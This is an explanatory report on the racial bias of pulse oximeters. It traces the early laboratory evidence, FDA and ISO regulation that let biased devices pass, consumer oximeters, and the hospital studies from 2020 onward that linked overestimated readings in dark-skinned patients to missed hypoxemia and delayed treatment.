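### How good was the case for doing nothing?

Doctors had a respectable theoretical reason to doubt that skin pigment caused errors. Melanin does not pulse, so it should cancel out of the calculation, and Bothma and colleagues used this argument to support their result. Until 2005, it was reasonable to think that the scattered reports of error might have some other cause. After that, the theory needed revising, because readings from three devices had contradicted it under controlled conditions.

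The claim that errors were small at ordinary saturations also had support. If errors in the 80 to 90% range followed a bell curve, the 2005 figures imply that only about 1 reading in 150 would be 5 or more points too high in dark skin, enough to turn an SaO2 of 87% into a reading of 92%. The true figure for a single device may be higher, but no result in the experiment suggested that occult hypoxemia would be as common as hospital records later showed. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation also noted, in *APSF Statement on Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone* (2021), that the bias had been smaller in the laboratory than in the hospital data. Even in 2022, Shi and colleagues pooled the available studies and found an average bias of 1.11 points in dark skin, which they described as small.

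A bias of this size rarely matters for a patient whose reading stays near 100%, but there was much less reason to dismiss it for patients near a treatment threshold. The Nellcor had shown a difference at every level of oxygen, and Jubran and Tobin had already found that a target of 92% did not work for half the Black patients in their study. Their patients were on ventilators, so the evidence did not come only from healthy volunteers with an SaO2 of 65%.

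Doctors could also point to conflicting studies. The results still conflict on a simple count, since half of the 18 prospective clinical studies reviewed by Martin, Johns and colleagues found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. But by 2005 much of the conflict had a good explanation. Studies of well-oxygenated patients tended to miss the error because it grew as oxygen fell, and many had few participants with dark skin. One of the larger negative studies, of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, included only one person with dark skin.

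Another reason the evidence had little effect was the value of the device, which Bickler ranks second only to the thermometer among clinical monitors. That was a strong reason to keep it, but hospitals could have gone on using it while a warning was printed, new models were tested on more dark-skinned volunteers and the results were published.

The experiments had also not shown that the error harmed patients, because they tested only volunteers. Feiner and colleagues thought the bias was large enough to matter clinically at saturations below 80%, but wanted further research to confirm their findings in the relevant patients. Little of this research followed, which weakens the case for inaction. The largest bedside study in the review to find the error came in 2018. It tested 394 critically ill adults in Australia and New Zealand and estimated the difference between light and dark skin at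 2.4 points. Hospitals could have used their own records to look for the problem much earlier, at little cost.

### What the manufacturers did

Most of what is publicly known about the manufacturers' reaction comes from Bickler. In Fauzia's *Meet the Scientists Who Want to Make Medical Devices Work for Everyone* (2023), Bickler says that the 2005 study "was largely ignored" and that companies found it inconvenient to accept a flaw in how they tested and calibrated their devices. The companies sold mainly in Europe, the United States and Japan, and had little interest in anything that made the product more complicated. Bickler told Purtill that there was "a lot of inertia and denial in the industry".

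Bickler was describing events from almost twenty years earlier, and scientists often feel that their papers deserved more attention. Still, manufacturers pay the UCSF laboratory to test oximeters, so Bickler knew the companies well and had some reason not to offend them. His account also fits Tobin and Jubran's complaint that no manufacturer they knew of had tried to build in a correction.

The companies have said little. Purtill contacted the manufacturers and retailers that Aboelata's clinic was suing over the devices, and those that answered declined to comment on the case. MM+M's *Despite readings skewed by race, pulse oximeter makers stand by their devices* reported that manufacturers still defended the devices' accuracy. Masimo's chief medical officer told KFF Health News (2024), in *FDA’s Promised Guidance on Pulse Oximeters Unlikely To End Decades of Racial Bias*, that the company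 would happily comply with any FDA guidance. All of these statements came after the 2020 study, and none explains what the companies did with the results in 2005.

At least one manufacturer may not fit Bickler's description. According to EMCrit, Nonin had promoted its PureSAT technology as a way to cope with skin pigment. Nonin's clip sensors also did comparatively well in both UCSF experiments, so a hospital that read the papers closely could have bought a less biased oximeter. But the papers covered only a few models, and buyers had no comparable public figures for most of the others.

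## Guidance that manufacturers were free to ignore (2013 to 2019)

In March 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include at least two people with dark skin when they test a new pulse oximeter. The UCSF laboratory had found eight years earlier that three oximeters read too high in dark skin. Manufacturers did not have to follow the recommendation, and even a company that followed it could sell a device that read several points too high in dark-skinned patients.

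### Clearance by comparison

Before a company can sell a new oximeter for medical use in the United States, the FDA has to agree that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. This is called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The manufacturer starts by choosing a predicate and comparing the new device with it. The FDA suggests a table with rows for the intended patients, where the sensor goes on the body, accuracy, safety and features such as alarms. For each difference, the manufacturer explains why it will not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the sensor or algorithm is new, the company normally adds a study that compares readings with blood samples from volunteers. FDA staff review the application and, if they find the devices equivalent, clear the new one for sale.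 It can then serve as the predicate for a later device. A company that significantly changes a cleared oximeter, such as by redesigning the sensor or rewriting the algorithm, has to apply again.

The FDA calls this standard comparative in its *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), though it adds that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie the decision. A comparison can catch a new device that is worse than the old one, but it easily misses a fault that both share. Suppose an oximeter from the 1980s reads 3 points too high in dark skin when oxygen is low. A rival model with the same two wavelengths and similar LEDs also reads 3 points too high, so its manufacturer has no difference to explain. Once cleared, the rival becomes a predicate for later models, and the same error can pass from model to model for decades.

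*The reckoning for racially biased pulse oximeters is coming due* (Healthcare IT News) dates the first clearances to the 1980s and reports hundreds since then that relied on old designs. *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map* (Chen, 2026) found 726 clearances under the main product code for oximeters, all with a predicate.

The chain of predicates cannot be the whole explanation, because manufacturers usually had to test new sensors and algorithms against arterial blood. A test sensitive to skin colour would have exposed the error, however many predicates the device had. But many clearances involved no new test on people. In an FDA sample of clearances from 2000 to 2020, 10 of the 34 from before the 2013 guidance and 22 of the 50 from after it had needed no clinical data. In those cases the company had typically made a limited change to its own product or left the oximetry unchanged. A device cleared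 in 2018 could therefore rely on a study done years before the FDA recommended how many volunteers should have dark skin.

Companies that built another firm's oximeter into their own equipment had an even shorter route to clearance. Under the 2013 guidance, the maker of a bedside monitor could give the FDA the clearance numbers of the oximeter inside it and skip the accuracy study. The maker then had to show, with an electronic simulator, that the monitor displayed the oximeter's readings correctly. This is a sensible check on the connection between the two devices, but it does not detect errors in the readings themselves.

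### What the FDA recommended

Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to satisfy the law. The FDA states at the start of the 2013 document that the guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and that "should" means recommended, "but not required". Companies could use any other approach that met the applicable laws and regulations. The law required manufacturers to apply for clearance, but the FDA cited no law or regulation for its advice on skin colour.

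Guidance can still influence companies, because one that departs from it has to persuade the FDA that its evidence is good enough. The FDA wrote in 2022 that it had "long required" data from people with different skin pigmentation. But half of the pre-guidance studies it sampled included no skin categories.

The 2013 guidance replaced a document from 1992, and the FDA took almost six years to finalise it after publishing a draft in July 2007. It recommended lowering the blood oxygen of at least ten healthy volunteers of varying age and sex and collecting at least 200 data points, each pairing an oximeter reading with a blood measurement. The volunteers were to have a range of skin colours, with at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, so two were enough in a group of up to 13.

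The 15% came from census figures on race in the United States, which are a poor measure of how dark anyone's skin is. The FDA also did not recommend a way to measure pigment, as it acknowledged in *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*, a November 2023 discussion paper. A manufacturer could decide by eye who counted as dark-skinned. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* compared a common visual scale with an instrument that measures skin colour, and found that the scale often classed people as dark-skinned when the instrument did not.

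Weak blood flow received even less attention. A company that wanted to advertise accuracy in patients with poor circulation could test the claim on a simulator, which has no skin, and the FDA recommended this method. Manufacturers therefore did not have to test people who had both dark skin and weak blood flow, the combination that later caused many misses in the study by Gudelunas and colleagues.

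### The international standard

Manufacturers who sell worldwide also design oximeters to meet a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Committees had revised it several times since the first version in 1992, and the FDA accepted it as a reference for clearance. The table compares the 2017 edition with the FDA's guidance, with Arms limits in percentage points.

| | FDA guidance, 2013 | ISO standard, 2017 |
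|---|---|---|
| Highest Arms, finger clips | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest Arms, ear clips and reflectance sensors | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Range of SaO2 | 70–100% | 70–100% |
| Dark-skinned volunteers | 2 people or 15%, whichever is larger | No number |
| Separate limit for dark skin | None | None |

Reflectance sensors have the light and the detector on the same side of the body, for example on the forehead. Martin and colleagues say that ISO expected at least ten volunteers, while the FDA says that the standard specified neither the number of people nor their demographics.

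ISO (2017) went further than the FDA in one respect, by requiring manufacturers to describe the skin colour, age and gender of their test subjects in the documents supplied with the device. It also required them to disclose anything known to interfere with accuracy, but skin pigment is not among its examples, which include bright light, movement, weak blood flow and certain dyes.

In a note to the standard, ISO acknowledges that separate figures for bias and scatter "also have value", but says it chose Arms because it believed more clinicians would understand it and because Arms sometimes represents overall accuracy better. Both reasons are fair if the aim is to describe a device in one number, but not if it is to find a consistent error in one group of patients.

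An ISO standard is no more binding than FDA guidance until a government adopts it. Martin and colleagues note that Britain's regulator expects devices to comply but does not require it. In the draft of the 2017 edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2016), the committees recommended that countries wait at least three years before making the new requirements compulsory for new designs, and at least five for equipment already in production.

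### How a device can pass and still fail a group

Consider a manufacturer that tests an oximeter on ten volunteers and takes 20 readings from each, which gives the 200 that the FDA recommended. Eight volunteers have light skin, and the device's readings in them have a bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points. Two have dark skin, and their readings have a bias of 3 points and the same standard deviation. The average squared error (bias squared plus variance) is 4 in the light-skinned group and 13 in the dark-skinned pair. For all ten people together:

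Arms² = (8 × 4 + 2 × 13) ÷ 10 = 5.8

Arms ≈ 2.4

The device passes both limits comfortably. For the dark-skinned pair alone, Arms is the square root of 13, or about 3.6, which exceeds the FDA's limit but not ISO's. The device would therefore pass the ISO standard even if every volunteer had dark skin.

The device could pass with a much larger error. If the bias in the two dark-skinned volunteers were 5 points, Arms for the whole group would be exactly 3.0, and the device would still pass under the FDA's guidance. A dark-skinned patient with an SaO2 of 87% would then typically get a reading of 92%, so occult hypoxemia would be the usual result at that oxygen level. Under ISO's limit of 4.0, the bias in these two volunteers could reach 7.7 points.

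Recruiting more volunteers with dark skin could prevent a device from being cleared, as Bickler and colleagues had feared in 2005. With the original bias of 3 points, the device in the example meets the FDA's limit if five of the ten volunteers have dark skin (Arms is then 2.9) but exceeds it if six do (3.1). The safest choice for a company was therefore to recruit only two such volunteers.

If the FDA had applied the same limit to dark-skinned volunteers separately, it would have caught the device in the example but missed smaller errors. Shi and colleagues pooled 3,270 pairs of measurements from dark-skinned people and found an average bias of 1.11 points, with an Arms of only 1.88. To catch an error of that size, a regulator has to limit the differential bias itself, an approach that appears in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance and in ISO (2026).

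Measuring such a difference also takes more than two people. The UCSF laboratory had noticed that each person has their own average error. Suppose these personal averages vary around the group's true bias with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of two people then has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √2, or about 1.1 points, so a measured bias of 1 point would be compatible with a true bias from about −1 to 3 points. Taking more readings from the same two people would hardly help, because it would only make the estimates of their personal averages more precise. With 20 people, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 1.7 points.

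The FDA recommended that manufacturers submit every reading, along with plots of each volunteer's errors. A reviewer who knew which volunteers had dark skin could have looked at their results separately. But as the FDA later noted, it had never recommended studies large enough to detect a difference between groups, so a reviewer who saw high readings in two volunteers with dark skin had little basis for objecting.

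Tests on real devices suggest that these weaknesses mattered in practice. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports tests of 34 oximeters, with results calculated for groups of 24 volunteers. Twenty-eight devices met ISO's limit and 22 met the FDA's. Eleven read higher in dark skin than in light, so at least five of those that met ISO's limit did too. Eighteen of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were included, and chance would affect the results even more in groups of ten.

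### What manufacturers reported

The FDA publishes a short summary of most clearances. Kadija Ferryman, who studies health policy at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues searched 767 of these summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in December 2024. Sleep Review gives their counts:

| Period | Summaries | With at least one term | Share |
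|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 | 25% |

Ferryman and colleagues concluded that the guidance had only a small effect. The true effect may have been even smaller, because the last period includes four years after a widely read hospital study of December 2020 drew attention to the problem, and some companies may have started mentioning skin colour for that reason. Many of the summaries that did mention skin colour described volunteers only as "light" or "dark", or gave just their race or ethnicity.

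A manufacturer may have tested dark-skinned people even if its summary leaves out skin colour. The FDA reviewed 44 of the full applications, which are much longer than the summaries, taking 22 from before the guidance and 22 from after. Skin categories appeared in 11 of the earlier studies (50%) and 21 of the later ones (95%). These figures suggest that nearly every manufacturer that submitted a study after 2013 reported something about its volunteers' skin.

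Part of the gap between 95% and 25% arises because the FDA left out clearances that needed no clinical data, while Ferryman and colleagues searched all the summaries they could find. Adding those 22 clearances back to the FDA's later sample gives 21 out of 44, or about half. *Testimony regarding pulse oximeters and race/ethnicity* (2024), from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports a similar share, with pigment categories in nine of the last 19 clearances of 2023. These samples are small and come from different years, so the match may be partly luck. The rest of the gap probably comes from information that companies gave the FDA but left out of the public summary. Researchers have since found similar omissions in the public records of AI medical devices.

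If most companies were recording skin colour by 2020, as the fuller files suggest, and the error was still there, the problem was largely that the FDA had recommended so little. The median study in its sample had 12 volunteers both before and after 2013, so the recommended 15% came to two people with dark skin. Most of the later studies used two to four skin-colour categories, often without defining them clearly. The FDA's review counts how many studies gave categories, but it doesn't report how many reached the 15% or how the devices performed in the dark-skinned volunteers.

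Doctors who read the instructions would have learned little more. Before the guidance, 2 of the 22 sampled labels listed dark skin as a possible cause of inaccurate readings. Afterwards, 6 of the 22 did, while 17 mentioned nail polish or artificial nails.

The FDA had some reason to keep the studies small, since researchers should not put more people than necessary through low oxygen and an arterial catheter. A group of ten or twelve can also give a usable estimate of a device's overall accuracy. But a manufacturer could have learned more about dark skin without adding volunteers, by recruiting five people with dark skin and five with light skin instead of two and eight. Estimates from five people would still have been rough, but far better than estimates from two.

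### Oximeters sold for wellness

All of this applied only to oximeters sold for medical use. Shops and websites also sold fingertip oximeters directly to the public, mostly for "general wellness" or sports and aviation. The FDA treats such products as low-risk and generally does not review them before sale. Their manufacturers needed no predicate or blood samples and had no Arms limit to meet.

The exemption depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. In *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), the FDA explains that an over-the-counter oximeter needs authorisation if the company intends it for medical purposes. As of late 2022, the agency had not cleared any such device. A company could therefore sell a clip that displayed an SpO2 reading, as a hospital device does, and avoid review by saying the reading was for hikers or pilots.

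People with a lung disease or a chest infection could easily buy the same clip and use its reading to decide whether to see a doctor. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, a systematic review, warns that consumer devices have also become part of clinical decisions and research. The people who rely on these devices mostly don't know how accurate they are. According to *Validation of a Smart Ring Oximeter in Individuals With Dark Skin Pigment*, most consumer oximeters sold in the United States have no FDA clearance, and their makers generally do not publish test results.

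*The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* independently tested popular models on 34 healthy volunteers using the FDA's method. Five models had an Arms above 3 points, and nine performed worse in the volunteers with the darkest skin than in those with the lightest. Some also fell short of their manufacturers' claims.

The FDA could have exempted consumer oximeters from review and still pressed companies to publish accuracy figures. The exemption itself can be defended, since reviewing every consumer gadget would be slow and costly, and a cheap oximeter may be better than none for someone who cannot get to a clinic. In February 2021, after sales had soared during the pandemic, the agency said that people should not use these devices for medical purposes. By then many people were using one at home to watch for Covid-19.

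## What the pandemic and later studies showed about harm to patients (2020 to 2026)

In 2020 the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas was watching an oximeter at home because her husband had Covid-19. Their doctor said he should return to hospital if the reading fell to 92% and stayed there, and most nights it hovered near that mark. Moran-Thomas looked into how the device worked and came across the UCSF experiments of 2005 and 2007, but found no sign that anyone had fixed the error. Her essay in Boston Review that August helped prompt a study of hospital records, published in December, which found that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

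### An essay and a ward full of Covid patients

For *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias*, Moran-Thomas (2020) asked manufacturers, doctors and regulators about the problem. Many replied, in effect, that the errors were still there but didn't matter. Several companies pointed to a 2017 study of 35 infants, whose thinner skin and lower melanin make them a poor guide to adults. One of the largest companies said it had reassuring internal data for a single line of models. A critical care specialist thought the errors would not change anyone's treatment at her hospital, but nobody there had collected evidence to check.

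Moran-Thomas had gone to an emergency department herself with trouble breathing, and her reading was 91%. Staff told her that a reading around 90% might mean she needed oxygen, while 91% meant wait and see, and they did not test her arterial blood. She is white, and she recovered. A Black patient with the same reading could already have had a true oxygen level below the threshold. She also pointed out that hospitals feed oximeter readings into software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, so the error can carry over into the predictions.

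Meanwhile, the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor was taking in many Covid patients from Detroit's overflowing hospitals. More of these patients were Black than was usual at Ann Arbor, and staff on the Covid unit were testing arterial blood unusually often. In an interview for *The pulse oximeter problem* (Sulaiman, 2026), Michael Sjoding, a doctor there, recalls seeing a reassuring reading of perhaps 98% on the monitor, followed by a blood result of 88%. Several colleagues had seen the same thing and were also puzzled.

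Boston Review reported that the essay caught these doctors' attention, and Salem Reporter confirms that Sjoding read it. Sjoding told Sulaiman that the doctors noticed the mismatches first, then learned of the old studies and "put two and two together". Their published letter cites the essay as its first reference. The doctors probably noticed the mismatches on the ward and got the idea of comparing patients by race from the essay.

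### Counting the misses

In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding's team searched the hospital's records for oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood test, then repeated the search in older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. They counted a case of occult hypoxemia when the oximeter showed 92 to 96% but the blood test showed an oxygen saturation (SaO2) below 88%.

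| | University of Michigan, January–July 2020 | 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of measurements | 10,789 | 37,308 |
| Black patients | 276 | 1,050 |
| White patients | 1,333 | 7,342 |
| Occult hypoxemia, Black patients | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 17.0% (160 of 939) |
| Occult hypoxemia, white patients | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The percentages cover only readings between 92 and 96% that were checked with a blood test, so they don't mean that one in nine Black patients had dangerously low oxygen. News reports were sometimes unclear about what the percentages covered. WCLK's *Devices Used In COVID-19 Treatment Can Give Errors For Patients* (2020) reported that 12% of normal-looking readings were misleading, without saying that the figure was for Black patients at one hospital.

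The rates hardly changed (11.4% and 3.6%) when the team adjusted the Michigan figures for age, sex and a score of how well the heart and circulation were working. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because the Black patients were sicker, with weaker blood flow to the fingers.

### Why hospital records changed minds

These records were in some ways worse evidence about the device than the UCSF experiments. Nobody had measured the patients' skin color, up to ten minutes could pass between the reading and the blood sample, and the data mixed different oximeters. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of Masimo's own devices, objected that Sjoding's team and nearly everyone who followed had generalized about pulse oximetry from data pooled across manufacturers. The objection is fair, because the UCSF experiments had already found large differences between brands.

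The experiments had reported an average error in percentage points, mostly at oxygen levels that few patients reach, and doctors had to work out what that meant on the ward. Sjoding told Sulaiman that earlier researchers had often found a small difference and concluded that it was probably not clinically important. His own team counted how often real patients had a normal reading that was wrong in a way that could hurt them. At these readings, a doctor would normally leave the patient's oxygen supply unchanged.

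This cannot be the full explanation, because Jubran and Tobin had asked much the same question about hospital patients in 1990. One difference in 2020 was the audience. Families were buying oximeters at pharmacies, Covid was killing Black Americans at a higher rate, and the Black Lives Matter protests had, in Sjoding's word, "primed" people to see what the result meant. His co-author Thomas Valley said in the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk* that many studies had found worse outcomes in Black patients without identifying the cause, and that the oximeter might be part of the reason.

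The other difference was that electronic records had made the result easier to check. A doubter in 1990 would have had to recruit patients, but by 2020 any large hospital system could repeat the analysis on data it already held, and several did so within two years. Sjoding recalls that manufacturers at first looked for flaws in the study, and that the repeat studies "took a bit of the heat off of us".

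### Outside intensive care

Most hospital patients are not critically ill, and it was unclear whether the finding applied to them. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) examined 30,039 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results from general wards in US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, SaO2 was below 88% in 19.6% of the pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of those from white patients. After adjustment for age, sex and illness, the gap was 4.0 percentage points. The rate among Hispanic patients was 16.2%, and their adjusted gap with white patients was 2.5 points.

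Valbuena and colleagues tested whether the delay between the two measurements caused the gap by repeating the analysis using only pairs taken within five minutes of each other, and then within two. The gap was 3.7 points for the five-minute limit and 4.6 points for the two-minute limit, so delay does not explain it.

The ratio between the groups was much smaller than in Michigan, about 1.3 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, mainly because the rate among white veterans was so high. The errors also varied widely. Valbuena and colleagues report a bias of 4.0 points and a standard deviation of 7.3 for Black patients, against 2.3 and 6.6 for white patients. By the usual formula, that gives an Arms of about 8.3 and 7.0, well above the FDA's limit of 3 for a new finger clip. Skin pigment is unlikely to explain an Arms of 7 in white patients. Some of the error must come from illness, weak blood flow and mistakes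 in ward records, where a sample from a vein may be recorded as arterial blood. The team discarded values below 70% to reduce the number of such samples but could not rule them out.

Results from other patient records fall between these two. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. In a table of earlier work, Al-Halawani and colleagues list a study of 26,603 intensive care patients by Henry's team, which found rates of 6.2% for Black patients, 3.6% for white patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients. Each of these studies found a higher rate in Black patients than in white patients, but the later ones found a smaller gap than the "three times as often" of the first.

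Valbuena and colleagues also tried to estimate the scale of the problem. The veterans' hospitals had recorded about 54 million readings of 92% or more in Black and white patients on general wards over the seven years. If the untested readings were wrong as often as the tested ones, the oximeters missed low oxygen in Black patients about 573,000 more times than they would have at the error rate for white patients. This estimate counts readings, not people, and it rests on a questionable assumption. Doctors tend to order a blood test when something worries them, so the tested readings were probably wrong more often than the rest.

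### From a wrong reading to a late treatment

An inaccurate oxygen reading harms a patient only if it changes their care. Covid offered a good test of this, because doctors used oxygen levels to decide who had a mild case and who needed treatment. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact*, Sudat, Wesson and colleagues (2023) studied patients at Sutter Health, a hospital network in northern California. They first estimated the error in 43,753 Black and white adults who had both measurements, then examined 8,735 adults who had come to an emergency department with Covid. MedTech Dive reports that oximeters overestimated Black patients' oxygen by about 1%, and that the analysis linked this to a 4.5-hour delay in starting supplemental oxygen. According to Plaisime, the error also affected who was admitted and who later had to come back.

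An error of one point can cause a delay of hours because decisions depend on a threshold. A patient whose oxygen is falling slowly may take hours to lose one more point, and until then the reading stays on the safe side of the threshold.

Another study, in *JAMA Network Open*, looked at patients whose blood test showed that they needed Covid therapy even though their oximeter read 94% or more. HCA Healthcare's *Faulty Oxygen Readings Delayed Care to Black and Hispanic Covid Patients* reports that this happened nearly 50% more often to Black patients than to white patients, and 18% more often to Hispanic patients. The pattern also extends beyond Covid. MDedge's *Pulse oximeters lead to less oxygen supplementation for people of color* covers a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that linked the devices to lower use of supplemental oxygen. Sjoding, this time commenting on other researchers' work,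 said the study showed that the discrepancies were clinically significant. He added that such data were needed to bring about change.

The evidence on organ damage and death is less direct. Valbuena and colleagues cite two independent analyses in which patients with occult hypoxemia had more organ failure and were more likely to die. But a failing circulation can weaken the pulse in the finger, which makes the oximeter less accurate, and can also kill the patient whatever the oximeter shows. In one of the analyses, patients with and without occult hypoxemia had similar organ-function scores at the time of the first blood test, and the scores diverged only afterwards. This makes it less likely that the patients' condition at the start explains the difference in outcomes, though a standard score can miss differences that matter.

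*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about how the clinical effects differ by race. Most studies showed separately that Black patients have more occult hypoxemia and that patients with occult hypoxemia do worse. Multiplying the two gives a plausible estimate of excess harm, but it assumes that occult hypoxemia causes the worse outcomes and does so equally in every group. The review also found suggestive evidence that Black patients whose low oxygen went undetected received poorer treatment than white patients whose low oxygen was also missed.

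Nobody has a reliable count of the patients who died because of the oximeter's bias. The evidence that it delayed treatment is considerably stronger.

### The patients whose blood nobody tested

All these comparisons of SpO2 with SaO2 share the weakness that their patients are not a random sample. A hospital record contains both values only if someone decided to draw arterial blood, and most patients never have the test.

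Unequal testing could create a racial gap in the records even if the oximeter were equally accurate for both groups. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients all have a reading of 94%, and 50 in each group have a true SaO2 below 88%. Doctors test 100 of the white patients and find 10 of the low ones, a rate of 10%. They are slower to test Black patients, so they test only the 50 who look most ill and find 8, a rate of 16%. The records would then show a higher rate of occult hypoxemia in Black patients, although the oximeter had made the same number of errors in each group.

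Valbuena and colleagues thought this was unlikely. Black veterans had slightly fewer blood tests, about 1.5 for every 1,000 days of oximeter monitoring, compared with 1.7 for white veterans. The researchers argued that selection could explain the gap only if doctors were better at spotting occult hypoxemia in Black patients while testing them less often, and they knew of no evidence for that. But the doctors in the example have no special skill. They wait for stronger signs of illness before testing a Black patient, and that alone produces fewer tests and a higher share of bad results.

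Selection bias casts doubt on the size of the gap on ordinary wards. It is less of a concern in intensive care, where many patients have a catheter in an artery and staff take blood samples routinely. The device's error is not just a result of selection, because it also appears in volunteers who all had their blood tested.

Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results*, avoided the problem by not using blood tests. They studied 3.5 million visits to the emergency departments of veterans' hospitals between 2014 and 2018. According to Stanford's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap*, they chose these departments because staff there put an oximeter on every patient at intake, so everyone has a reading, whatever the doctor thought of them later. The team compared the care that Black and white patients with the same reading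 received next.

They argue that oximeters read higher in darker skin, so a Black patient with a reading of 93% has, on average, less oxygen in the blood than a white patient with the same reading. If doctors allowed for this, Black patients would get more follow-up care than white patients at each reading. If doctors took the number at face value and treated everyone alike, both groups would get the same amount, which would be too little for the Black patients. But Black patients got significantly less, including less supplemental oxygen, which the World Health Organization lists as an essential treatment.

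In the 2025 working paper, Alsan and colleagues describe the device's bias as "propagated and amplified" in later care. The oximeter causes the propagation by hiding a difference in need, but it cannot cause the amplification on its own, because the patients being compared had the same reading. Something else must have led to the lower rate of care. Doctors may have taken Black patients' symptoms less seriously, or the hospitals that treated more Black patients may have given less follow-up care to everybody. Differences in illness could matter too. Among the ward patients in the study by Valbuena and colleagues, 57% of white veterans' records mentioned chronic lung disease, compared with 43% of Black veterans' records, and a doctor may well respond faster to a borderline reading in someone with bad lungs.

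An accurate oximeter would therefore remove only part of the disadvantage. Black patients with low oxygen would get lower readings and so more care than they do now, but they might still get less care than white patients with the same reading.

### Measuring skin instead of race

Hospital records list race, not skin colour, and the two match poorly. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (Marlar, Knabe and colleagues, 2024) included skin-colour scores for 579 surgical patients in California, on a scale from 0 (no pigment) to 10 (the darkest possible skin). Patients who described themselves as Black had scores from 1 to 9, and white patients had scores from 1 to 6. A study that sorts people by race therefore puts some light-skinned people in the "dark" group and some darker-skinned people in the "light" group, which will usually make the effect of pigment look smaller than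 it is. Race can also be associated with other differences, such as in illness or in the hospitals people use, and these can bias the result in either direction.

Marlar and colleagues found no clinically significant link between skin colour and error in the Masimo oximeters their hospital used, but their figures are consistent with a small one. As skin colour scores rose from 1 to 6 (higher is darker), the average error rose at every step, from 0.53 percentage points too low to 0.39 too high. Above 6 the average error varied erratically, but only 11 patients had skin that dark. As in the Johannesburg study of 1996, nearly all the patients were well oxygenated, with a median SaO2 of 97%. The skin colour scores came from trials that Masimo had sponsored.

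EquiOx was a study in the intensive care unit of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital from 2022 to 2024. The researchers measured patients' skin with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected light, and watched the oximeter reading and blood sample being taken at the same time. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) gives the results for 631 patients. The typical reading was too low in every skin group, by a median of 1.7 points overall. After adjustment, readings were 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin.

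Half a point is a small effect, and on average it brought the readings of dark-skinned patients closer to the truth. The danger lies in the readings that were too high, about 20% of the total. These were more common in patients with dark skin, low oxygen, a low body temperature or weak blood flow. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, and Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, called for larger studies with more dark-skinned patients and more low readings, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. *Utility of Skin Tone on Pulse Oximetry in Critically Ill Patients* (Hao, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study at Duke University that also measured skin tone, did find differences in performance, especially in darker skin.

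The English study of five fingertip models by Martin and colleagues shows how much a shift of about one percentage point can matter. The researchers counted how often each device showed more than 94%, which under the NHS guidance meant no need to seek help, when SaO2 was 92% or lower. This happened in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases in light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% in dark skin, depending on the model. Depending on the model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high in dark skin as in light skin.

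When many patients have oxygen saturation just below a threshold, a small upward bias in the oximeter can move many of their readings above it. If a patient's SaO2 is exactly 92% and the oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, it will read above 94% about 16% of the time with no bias, and 40% of the time with a bias of 1.5 points.

The same ranges show that the risk of a miss depends heavily on the device model. A light-skinned patient using the worst of the five devices was more likely to have a miss than a dark-skinned patient using the best. The models with fewer misses read lower in everyone, so they gave more false alarms. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin because the devices read higher in them, which also made misses more common.

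One manufacturer's data suggest that the error can be very small, at least in healthy people. Khanna, Beard and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*, pooled nine studies of GE HealthCare's TruSignal sensor, with 10,800 measurements from 131 volunteers. At an SaO2 of 70 to 80%, the sensor read 0.58 points too high in darker skin and 0.30 points too high in lighter skin. The UCSF laboratory had found biases of 2 points or more in dark skin in that range. Over the full SaO2 range, the root-mean-square error (Arms) was 1.71 in darker skin and 1.64 in lighter skin. The only case of occult hypoxemia was marginal, with a reading of 92.0% and an SaO2 of 87.4%.

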